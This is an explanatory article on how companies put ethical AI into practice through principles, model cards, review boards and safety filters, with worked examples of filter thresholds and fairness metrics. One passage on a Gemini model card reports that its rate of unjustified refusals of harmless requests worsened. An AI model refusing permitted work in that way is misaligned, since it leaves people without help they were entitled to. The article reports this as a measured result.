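# Ethical AI in practice: model cards, review boards and safety filters

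## What do companies mean by ethical AI, and what do they do about it?

Ethical AI is the idea that people who build and use artificial intelligence should hold it to moral standards. The AI should treat people fairly, avoid harming them, respect their privacy and be open to inspection. Companies more often use the terms "responsible AI" or "trustworthy AI", which mean much the same. Most of them start with AI principles, a short public list of the values their AI should respect. They try to apply these values to their products mainly through documents that describe their models, internal reviews of new products and uses, and filters that block some of a model's inputs and outputs.

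The procedures exist because a principle does not settle a decision. Suppose a company has promised that its AI will be fair, and one of its teams has built a face-recognition feature. The promise does not specify who must be treated fairly or how much error is allowed. One engineer points to the high average accuracy, another to the worse results for darker-skinned women, and both can quote the same principle in support. Frey (2020), writing from inside Google Cloud, the company's business-computing arm, conceded in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that two years after publication, Google's principles "rarely give us direct answers". On face recognition, Google decided to offer a narrow service that recognises celebrities. People had to reach that decision by argument, because the words "avoid unfair bias" do not dictate it. Frey had also tried to write a checklist that would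 sort acceptable products from unacceptable ones, and concluded that it could not be done, since the answer depends on the technology, the data, the use and the setting together, and no two cases match.

### The wave of principles

Most lists of ethical principles for AI date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, while universities, professional societies and international bodies issued most of the rest. Thirty-four came from the United States or the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

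The researchers grouped the contents under eleven values. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

The documents agree less than these counts suggest. A document scored for transparency if it mentioned explainability, disclosure, communication or any of several related ideas, so the 73 documents counted don't necessarily call for the same thing. Jobin and colleagues found that the proposed disclosures ranged from source code to the limits of the system to the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies leaned towards technical solutions. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness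 and bias. Some of the values also conflict. For example, a developer who wants to reduce bias may need more data about more people, who have a claim to control their data. The documents left unclear which value should give way in such a case, and who should decide.

Two of the best-known lists, Google's and Microsoft's, show the same pattern. Google published its principles in June 2018, and the timing appeared deliberate. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the company had confirmed only days earlier that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. In 2017, Microsoft set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, which helped draft the six principles the company adopted in 2018. The table pairs Google's 2018 objectives with Microsoft's six principles where they overlap.

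| Google, 2018 | Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Fairness |
| Be built and tested for safety | Reliability and safety |
| Incorporate privacy design principles | Privacy and security |
| Be accountable to people | Accountability |
| No separate objective; explanations come under accountability | Transparency |
| No separate objective | Inclusiveness |
| Be socially beneficial | No separate principle |
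| Uphold high standards of scientific excellence | No separate principle |
| Be made available for uses that accord with these principles | No separate principle |

Unlike Microsoft's list, Google's original list, which the company revised in February 2025, also named four kinds of application it would not pursue. They were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Outsiders can check a prohibition more easily than an aspiration, because they can at least catch a company building a weapon. But the first prohibition had an exception for cases where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and Google would decide when they did. CBS News noted when the list came out that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not specify how anyone would hold the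 company to it.

IBM goes furthest in explaining what it means by human values. One of the four "pillars" in its current statement is "Fairness and Human Value Alignment", which it illustrates by saying that a system should not generate hateful or abusive content or carry out harmful actions. Engineers can build and test for these requirements, but they cover much less than a customer might expect from the phrase "human values".

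Large companies usually turn their principles into more specific rules for engineers. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, in place since 2019, turns the six principles into requirements that product teams must meet before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rewritten version with separate requirements for models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Companies apply such rules to products largely through the three instruments described below.

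### The three instruments

A model card is a structured document stating what a model is, what it is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, at a length of one or two pages. The organisation that built the model writes the card and publishes it alongside the model, so that others can read it when deciding whether to use the model. A card might warn, for example, that a text classifier is unsuitable for very short passages. Model cards primarily serve transparency, but they also serve fairness because the proposal asks for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group of people or each condition. A single average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. A card only makes a difference if its readers act on it.

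A review board is a group inside a company that approves, changes or refuses AI products, customer deals or uses on ethical grounds. Names and structures vary. At IBM, trained representatives in the business units handle ordinary concerns and pass the hard ones to a central board. Microsoft runs a programme for what it calls sensitive uses, those that could seriously affect a person's life opportunities, safety or human rights. Boards act earlier than model cards do and, unlike cards, can stop a product. At Google Cloud, according to Frey, one review examines products in development and another examines deals for custom AI well before anyone signs them. Boards serve accountability, because identifiable people have to answer for a decision, though the questions they discuss may concern any value on the list.

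A safety filter is a classifier outside the main model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes filters for its Gemini models that run on Google's servers and check both the prompt and the response. The company that supplies the model usually builds the filter and lets customers adjust parts of it, but they cannot switch off fixed blocks, such as the one against child sexual abuse material. The filter runs after the model's release, on every request, perhaps millions of times a day. Its purpose is safety, or non-maleficence in the older vocabulary.

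The use of one of these tools can lead to the use of another. A review at Google Cloud can end with an instruction to publish a model card, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists cards, launch reviews and filters as parts of one process.

How well the process works in ordinary companies is harder to establish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. It found that awareness had grown, that the work had become more professional and routine, and that companies had adopted more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. It also found staff who lacked training and support from their organisations, and tools that did not fit their products. More than half of the paper's authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a good view of the field but also a stake in it. A larger limitation is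 that 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review offers decent evidence about what practitioners do and complain of, but very little about whether any of it makes products better.

### Developer, deployer and user

Responsibility for each instrument depends on each party's role. The developer builds a model, the deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and the user types the question or uploads the photograph. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Gemini, Google is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the bank's customer is the user. One company can hold two of these roles at once. Microsoft built the image model MAI-Image-2, runs it in its own Bing Image Creator, and also offers it to other firms for their products.

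The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines these roles slightly differently. Under *Article 3*, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, or that has a system developed and offers it under its own name. The bank may therefore be a provider of its assistant, even though it never trained a model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not one.

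Some of the people with the most at stake in an AI system do not use it themselves. When a recruiter runs a job applicant's CV through a ranking tool, for example, the applicant may not know that the tool exists. Mitchell and colleagues included these "impacted individuals" among the intended readers of model cards, and suggested that they might use a card to seek a remedy.

### How a filter sorts messages

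A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, which reads an email and gives it a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which an email counts as spam, and the program then moves those emails to the spam folder.

A safety filter works like a spam filter, but it scores messages for a category such as harassment instead of spam. The ten messages to a chatbot below, and their scores, are invented. A human reader has judged four of the messages harmful. The filter blocks any message that scores at or above the threshold.

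| Message | Human judgement | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time does the library close? | Harmless | 0.02 | Allow | Allow |
| Help me write a birthday card for my sister. | Harmless | 0.05 | Allow | Allow |
| Add a line saying I know where she parks at night. | Harmful | 0.30 | Allow | Allow |
| My boss humiliated me. How do I complain? | Harmless | 0.35 | Allow | Allow |
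| Which insults do the bullies use in chapter three? | Harmless | 0.45 | Allow | Allow |
| Tell Sam he's a donkey for beating me at chess again. | Harmless | 0.55 | Block | Allow |
| Make this text to my ex crueller. | Harmful | 0.65 | Block | Allow |
| Text Dad: forget the cake and I'll kill you, love Mia. | Harmless | 0.75 | Block | Allow |
| Draft a note to frighten my neighbour into moving out. | Harmful | 0.85 | Block | Block |
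| Write ten messages telling Dana nobody wants her here. | Harmful | 0.95 | Block | Block |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks five messages. Two of them, about the chess game and the cake, are harmless, so they are false positives. The filter misses one harmful message, the veiled threat about the parking place, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 2 out of 6, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, here 1 out of 4, or 25%.

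Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the jokes through and reduces the false positive rate to zero, but it also lets through the request for a crueller text, so the filter now misses two of the four harmful messages (50%). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four harmful messages but also blocks four of the six harmless ones (67%), including the employee's question about how to complain about being humiliated.

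No threshold classifies every message correctly, because the veiled threat scores lower than four of the harmless messages. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a classifier that scores messages more accurately. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding whom to inconvenience and whom to leave exposed, and a company's principles do not specify where to set it. The human judgements in the second column can also be disputed, because the request for a crueller text might come from a novelist.

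A filter's error rates can mislead when harmful messages are rare, as one would expect on most services. If 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 25% will block 75 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

### Outside the model

None of these measures changes the model itself. Developers can also train a model to behave well. In fine-tuning, they continue its training on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, they score its answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods change the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. Google's progress report describes training separately from "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters, which the company uses as additional layers.

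The layers are there because training is imperfect. Google warns customers that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone asks for them outright. A filter may catch such a response, but according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, it then clears the text without giving the model any feedback. If someone repeats the request, the model may well write the same answer, which the filter will have to catch again.

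## What does a model card say, and how does it make fairness measurable?

The error rates above for a safety filter are averages over everyone who writes to the chatbot. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages overall might block 1% of the messages from most users and 10% of those from a minority. Model cards are a response to cases in which nobody noticed such a difference until it had hurt someone. Mitchell and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with these models gave buyers very little warning.

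Other industries made the same mistake earlier. Crash-test engineers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results broken down by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wanted machine learning developers to report their models' results in the same way.

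### The nine sections of the template

A card opens with a Model Details section, which lists who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of algorithm it uses, what licence covers it, and where to send questions. The developer's name can alert a reader to a conflict of interest, and the version number lets an engineer match a known bug to the right release. Developers may keep trade secrets out of this section.

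Intended Use covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind. It also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea borrowed from the warning labels on food and toys. These should include tasks that people are likely to try but the model would do badly, with a pointer to something better if possible. For example, a card for a classifier of black-and-white photographs might refer readers to the same group's colour version.

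The Factors section covers whatever could make the model work better or worse, including groups of people, instruments and the environment. A face detector, for example, may depend on the camera and lens, and may fail in dim light or humid air. The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the factors that were tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. A developer who knows that skin type affects face detection, but has no test photographs labelled by skin type, therefore has to disclose that gap.

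In the Metrics section, developers explain which performance measures they chose, at what threshold, and how certain the figures are. The choice of measure favors some people's interests over others'. The operator of a surveillance camera wants few false negatives, because each one is a person the system failed to spot, while the people walking past it want few false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why. They suggest that a digital card could have a slider for readers to move the threshold and see the effect on the results.

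Two sections describe data. In Evaluation Data, the developer names the test sets, explains why they were chosen and describes any preparation, such as cropping the images. The test sets should include difficult cases as well as typical ones, and some should be public so that others can repeat the test. A model for a workplace whose staff are all much alike should also be tested on a second set that includes children, elderly people and outsiders. The Training Data section should ideally give the same detail. If the training data are confidential, the developer should at least give a basic account of how the groups are distributed in them.

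The Quantitative Analyses section contains the disaggregated evaluation. It gives results first for single groups (women, men, younger people, older people) and then for combinations, such as older women. The combinations matter because a model can have good average results for each of two groups but bad results for people who belong to both. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

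Finer groups also contain fewer people, which makes the figures less reliable. If a test set includes 20 older women and the model gets two of them wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend including such intervals in the model card where possible. Comparing groups also requires a record of each person's race or gender, which raises questions of privacy and of who decides how people are labelled. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people have chosen for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

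The last two sections are less structured. Under Ethical Considerations, developers are asked whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about health or safety, who it might harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what they did about it. Caveats and Recommendations covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suspect that published cards often lack ethical detail partly because the template lists ethics as a vague item near the end.

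Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term. They presented cards as one tool among several, to be used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

### A smile detector and a toxicity scorer

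The paper contains two finished cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed it for light uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, finding smiling photographs in an album or describing a picture to a blind person. They ruled out using it to detect emotion because the people who labelled the photographs had judged the shape of the mouth, not the feeling behind it.

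The model card for a smile detector reports four error rates from tests on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They are the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of faces labelled as smiling that are not smiling) and the false omission rate (the share of faces labelled as not smiling that are smiling). At a threshold of 0.5, all four were between 4% and 14%.

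The results were less even when broken down by age and gender. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so the model was more often wrong when it reported a smile on an older man's face. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse audience, that it suits tasks where finding a smile matters more than confirming its absence, and that further training on photographs of older men might help.

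CelebA has no labels for race or skin type, so it could not be used to test for the problem that had prompted the proposal. The card lists both as relevant factors but gives no results for either. The age and gender labels that CelebA does have are annotators' judgements from appearance, with only two options for each.

The other card describes a model from Perspective API, a service developed by Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. Under its definition, a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable enough that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw intended the score to help human moderators and give commenters feedback, and advised against fully automated moderation.

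Real comments make awkward test data for this model because those that mention certain groups are disproportionately abusive, so the researchers used artificial sentences. They took toxic and harmless templates and inserted each identity term in turn, so that every group appeared in the same sentences. They then measured how well the scores separated toxic from harmless comments for each term. They used a version of the AUC, which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and which does not depend on any threshold.

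The first version of the model performed badly for several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". By the fifth version, after Jigsaw had worked on the problem, performance was much more even across terms. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams might catch such biases earlier if they had to fill in a card at every release. That is plausible, but the example does not show it, because users of the first version had already found the fault without a card.

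The word "group" also means something different on each card. It refers to the people in the photographs for the smile detector, but to the people mentioned in the comments for the toxicity scorer. The toxicity results therefore don't show whether the model treats gay and straight commenters alike.

### Fairness as a formula

Once a developer has error rates for each group, "fair" can mean that a particular rate is the same for all of them. Suppose a clinic screens people from two groups, A and B, for a disease, and the test flags those who seem to have it. Writing P(x | y) for the probability of x among people of whom y is true, three common definitions are:

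- Equal false positive rates: P(flagged | healthy, A) = P(flagged | healthy, B)
- Equal true positive rates: P(flagged | ill, A) = P(flagged | ill, B)
- Equal precision: P(ill | flagged, A) = P(ill | flagged, B)

The true positive rate is the share of ill people whom the test detects, or 100% minus the false negative rate. "Equality of opportunity" means equal true positive rates across groups, and "equality of odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are ill, or 100% minus the false discovery rate. The smile detector's false discovery rate for older men therefore shows that it failed on equal precision.

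Each definition addresses a reasonable complaint. A healthy person can object to facing a higher risk of a false alarm than a healthy person in the other group. A sick person can object to a higher risk of being missed. A doctor needs a positive result to mean the same thing whichever group the patient is in.

Now suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have the disease, and the test works equally well on both, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The clinic tests 100 people from each group.

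| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy | 50 | 80 |
| Healthy but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Healthy and cleared | 40 | 64 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

A positive result is right 80% of the time for group A but 50% of the time for group B, even though the test makes errors at the same rates in both groups. This is because group B has more healthy people who can be flagged by mistake and fewer ill people to detect. For the same reason, most of the blocked messages were harmless when harmful ones were rare.

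### Why the definitions conflict

One might hope to repair the test so that precision matches too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short equation why this cannot work. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property, and let FPR and TPR be the false and true positive rates. Then, for any yes-or-no test:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

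The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, the test produces N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. The ratio of false positives to true positives equals (1 − precision) / precision, and rearranging gives the equation. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must also differ unless the test produces no false positives.

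In the example, raising B's precision to 80% while still catching 80% of its ill members requires a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Healthy members of A would then be four times as likely as healthy members of B to get a false alarm. The clinic would also need a better test for B, because raising the existing test's threshold would miss more ill people. If the clinic instead lowered A's precision to 50% and kept its true positive rate at 80%, A's false positive rate would rise to 80%. The test would then flag ill and healthy members of A at the same rate, making it no more useful than picking people at random.

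This arithmetic underlies a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating, and called the tool biased. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Of these defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

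Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should turn out to have the property.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property should get the same average score in both groups.
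- Balance for the positive class: people with the property should get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts every case perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. A tool can come close to meeting all three only when the data come close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to human judges and doctors as much as to software, because it does not depend on how the scores were produced. Meeting all three conditions does not make a score useful, since a tool that gives everybody the same average score meets them when base rates are equal.

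Somebody therefore has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum is two years longer than the minimum and the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve 3.6 months more on average than those in the second. Where a high score brings help, such as a place on a support programme, the people the tool misses have most reason to complain. In hiring or admissions, the relevant measure may be whether the tool selects the same share of each group, which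 Chouldechova calls statistical parity. The screening test fails that too, since it flags 50% of A and 32% of B.

Not every disparity is mathematically unavoidable, and someone may be at fault. A group may get worse results because its base rate differs or because the model works badly on it, and the remedies are different. The smile detector's high false discovery rate for older men could arise because fewer of them smiled in the photographs or because the model misread their faces. A reader could not tell which from that figure alone, but could with the full set of error rates, by solving Chouldechova's equation for the base rate. This is a good argument for the template's requirement that developers publish all of them.

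The formulas also depend on the labels being correct. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, because that is what the records contain. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate will be too high, and a tool can satisfy any of these definitions while repeating the bias in the records. Base rates for smiling don't have this problem, but many of the decisions that people most want to be fair, such as whom to release, hire or lend to, depend on records shaped by other people's decisions.

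### Related documents

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to accompany documents about data. The best known of these is the datasheet for datasets, which takes its name and approach from the datasheets for electronic components. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), datasheets and similar data cards record a dataset's characteristics, how people collected and processed it, and its purpose. For example, a datasheet for CelebA could explain who decided which faces looked old.

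IBM's FactSheets cover more than model cards do because they describe the whole AI system in which a model runs. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared three documentation frameworks and found that only IBM's included a question about how developers keep a system accurate over time. Model cards lack this, which matters because they report a test taken before release. A fraud detector can pass that test and then become less accurate as criminals change their methods.

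A system card is a longer document that describes a model as released, including its safeguards and the safety tests behind the release. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The safeguards belong in the document because they can change what a customer gets. A review of the system card for the next versions, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, explains that the two products are the same model, but Fable has classifiers on top. A card about the model alone could not show this difference. System cards are also far longer than the one or two pages of the original proposal. This one exceeds 200 pages, much of it on safety and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended.

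In 2026 Microsoft began using new templates for application cards and platform cards, and it has published 20 of these cards since January. An application card describes a finished product such as a chatbot, and a platform card describes a service on which customers build their own. Both cover capabilities, limitations, safety components and the steps a customer should take. Microsoft reasons that developers once assessed risk for a single model with known training data and a defined use, whereas its current products often combine several models with outside tools and data. It also redesigned its model cards, partly to satisfy new laws. One clear advantage of an application card over a model card is that the developer can again describe an intended use in concrete terms, because a product has a purpose.

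### A card for a model that can do almost anything

The original template works best for a model with one job. Google now publishes cards for its Gemini models, which write software, answer questions, and interpret images, audio and video. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, keeps several of the template's headings. The table compares it with the smile detector's card.

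| | Smile detector, 2018 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photographs, describing pictures to blind people | Software engineering, agent tasks, complex knowledge work |
| Unsuitable uses | Detecting emotion | None listed; refers to an earlier card |
| Training data | A named public dataset | Refers to an earlier card |
| Test data | A separate part of the same dataset | Benchmarks, with methods on another web page, and internal safety tests |
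| Error measures | Four error rates at a stated threshold | Changes in safety scores since the previous model |
| Results by group of people | Age and gender | None |

The intended uses on Gemini 3.8 Flash's model card exclude hardly anything. "Complex knowledge workflows" could describe most office jobs, and the recommended audience of "users, developers, and enterprises" covers anyone who might want the model. The known limitations are similarly general. They include hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), occasional slowness and a knowledge cutoff date. A hospital could not tell from these whether the model summarises patient notes well.

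For acceptable uses, the card refers readers to the previous model's card, which refers them to the one before it. The references continue through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and end at *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Frequent releases help explain this practice. Google DeepMind published the cards for versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, according to its *Model cards* page, and each model is a modest revision of the last. Describing only the changes saves effort, but a customer has to open six documents to find the acceptable uses.

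Google's list of prohibited uses includes breaking the law, compromising security, and producing hateful or misleading material. These prohibitions differ from the out-of-scope uses in the original template. The smile detector's developers warned against using it to detect emotions because it would do so badly, whereas Google forbids fraud because its model might be good at it. Both warnings are useful, but a prohibition does not help an honest customer find out where the model is likely to fail.

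The reported results have changed as much as the uses. For safety, Google DeepMind gives only the difference from Gemini 3.7 Flash, in percentage points. The score for harmful text improved by 0.4 points, unjustified refusals got worse by 1.1, and safety in languages other than English got worse by 5.4. The company calls the last change a slight regression and says its manual review found that most of the losses on these tests were false alarms or not egregious. Outsiders can't judge whether the regression is slight without a starting figure, because a rise from 1% to 6.4% would be far more alarming than one from 30% to 35.4%. Readers also can't add up the changes from one card to the next, since Google revises its tests and warns that results on different cards are not directly comparable.

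The multilingual score is the closest the card comes to a disaggregated result, but it combines all the languages into one number. A firm with customers in Poland and Vietnam could not tell whether the decline affected Polish or Vietnamese.

Some of the space in model cards now goes to dangers that a smile detector doesn't pose. Google DeepMind reported tests of whether Gemini 3 Pro could help people make weapons, attack computer systems or manipulate others. The model solved 11 of 12 hard problems in an older set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set. Google concluded that it had not reached any of the capability levels the company treats as critical. Google drew a similar conclusion about Gemini 3.8 Flash from the tests on version 3.7, because it judged 3.8 Flash not meaningfully more capable in these areas.

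Other developers still test for bias, but in a different form. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tested political even-handedness and used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. A question might ask whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to decide. A model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. This test is useful, but it does not measure whether the model serves older and younger users equally well.

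The change is partly justified, because the fairness formulas need a decision, a correct answer to compare it with, and people who belong to groups. A smile detector comes with all three, but a general-purpose model has none of them until a deployer gives it a task, so Google cannot calculate a false positive rate for Gemini in the abstract. This does not justify everything the card leaves out, though. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers could compare word-error rates across demographic groups for speech recognition systems, and translation scores for translation systems. Gemini accepts audio, and Google could test how accurately it transcribes speakers of different ages or with different accents without knowing what any customer will use it for.

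For most decisions about people, the deployer has to do the evaluation. An employer who uses Gemini to shortlist job applicants can compare the share of women it selects with the share of men, if it knows the applicants' sex. True and false positive rates are harder to obtain, because the employer will never learn how the people it turned away would have done in the job.

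## How much do published cards disclose, and does anyone act on them?

An employer who has to test a model for a particular job usually starts with what its developer has published. Some developers publish a great deal and others hardly anything. Researchers have measured this difference on Hugging Face, a website where anybody can upload a model for others to download, and among the companies that build the best-known models.

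### Cards on Hugging Face

The largest count, by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) in *What's documented in AI?*, covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It found cards for 32,111 of them, fewer than half, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords associated with each standard section.

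| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few reported how well it worked or where it failed. Popular models had fuller cards, yet 61 of the top 100 had no section on limitations. The evaluation sections usually gave one result for a whole test set, so readers could not see how the model performed for a particular group, such as older women. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended use mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

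Sections on limitations became rarer between 2020 and 2022, while sections on environmental impact became more common. Software accounted for much of the environmental increase. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 appear to come from tools that build a model and automatically write part of its card, including an estimate of carbon emissions. Automation makes it easy to disclose facts that software can measure, but it helps less with limitations, which a developer has to look for.

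These percentages are rough because a keyword search will miss some section names and will count a section that contains a single vague sentence. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, later found 947 different section names in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, with usage information under 97 different labels. The percentages also do not describe large companies. Liang, Rajani and colleagues found in the journal version of their study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), that organisations wrote limitations sections more often than individuals did.

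Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 ethical requirements, mostly from published guidelines, and looked for them in ten of the fuller cards. Earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025. The praised cards covered 13 requirements between them, and the trending ones covered 11. All ten gave some information about the quality of the data, the training or the results. None explained how users could understand or override the model's predictions, and none discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness. Developers who mentioned possible bias did not describe how they had looked for it or reduced it.

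Ten cards is a small sample, and some of the gaps are not the developers' fault. For example, one requirement is to explain how users learn that they are dealing with an AI, but the developer of a downloadable model can't know this because each deployer decides it. Developers are responsible, however, for omitting their tests for bias.

### An experiment with 42 cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect what people do. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They used 92 similar models that received no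 new card as a control group, to account for site-wide changes.

In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly in the control group. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%.

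With so few models, chance could easily explain why the batches differ. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the control group too. The researchers call for larger trials, and they left the experiment out of the abstract of the journal version.

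Even a solid effect on downloads would leave open the more important question of whether the models suited people's purposes, because a download count only measures how many times people fetched a model. If cards work as intended, they should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn that the model is wrong for them. A new card might also attract users simply because it explains how to run the model.

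### The Transparency Index

The best-known measure of how much big developers disclose is an annual score out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third and most recent edition, which covers 13 companies. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as Gemini, that others can adapt to many tasks. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. The researchers count anything public, not only model cards, and invite companies to write a report for the Index. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the companies can then object.

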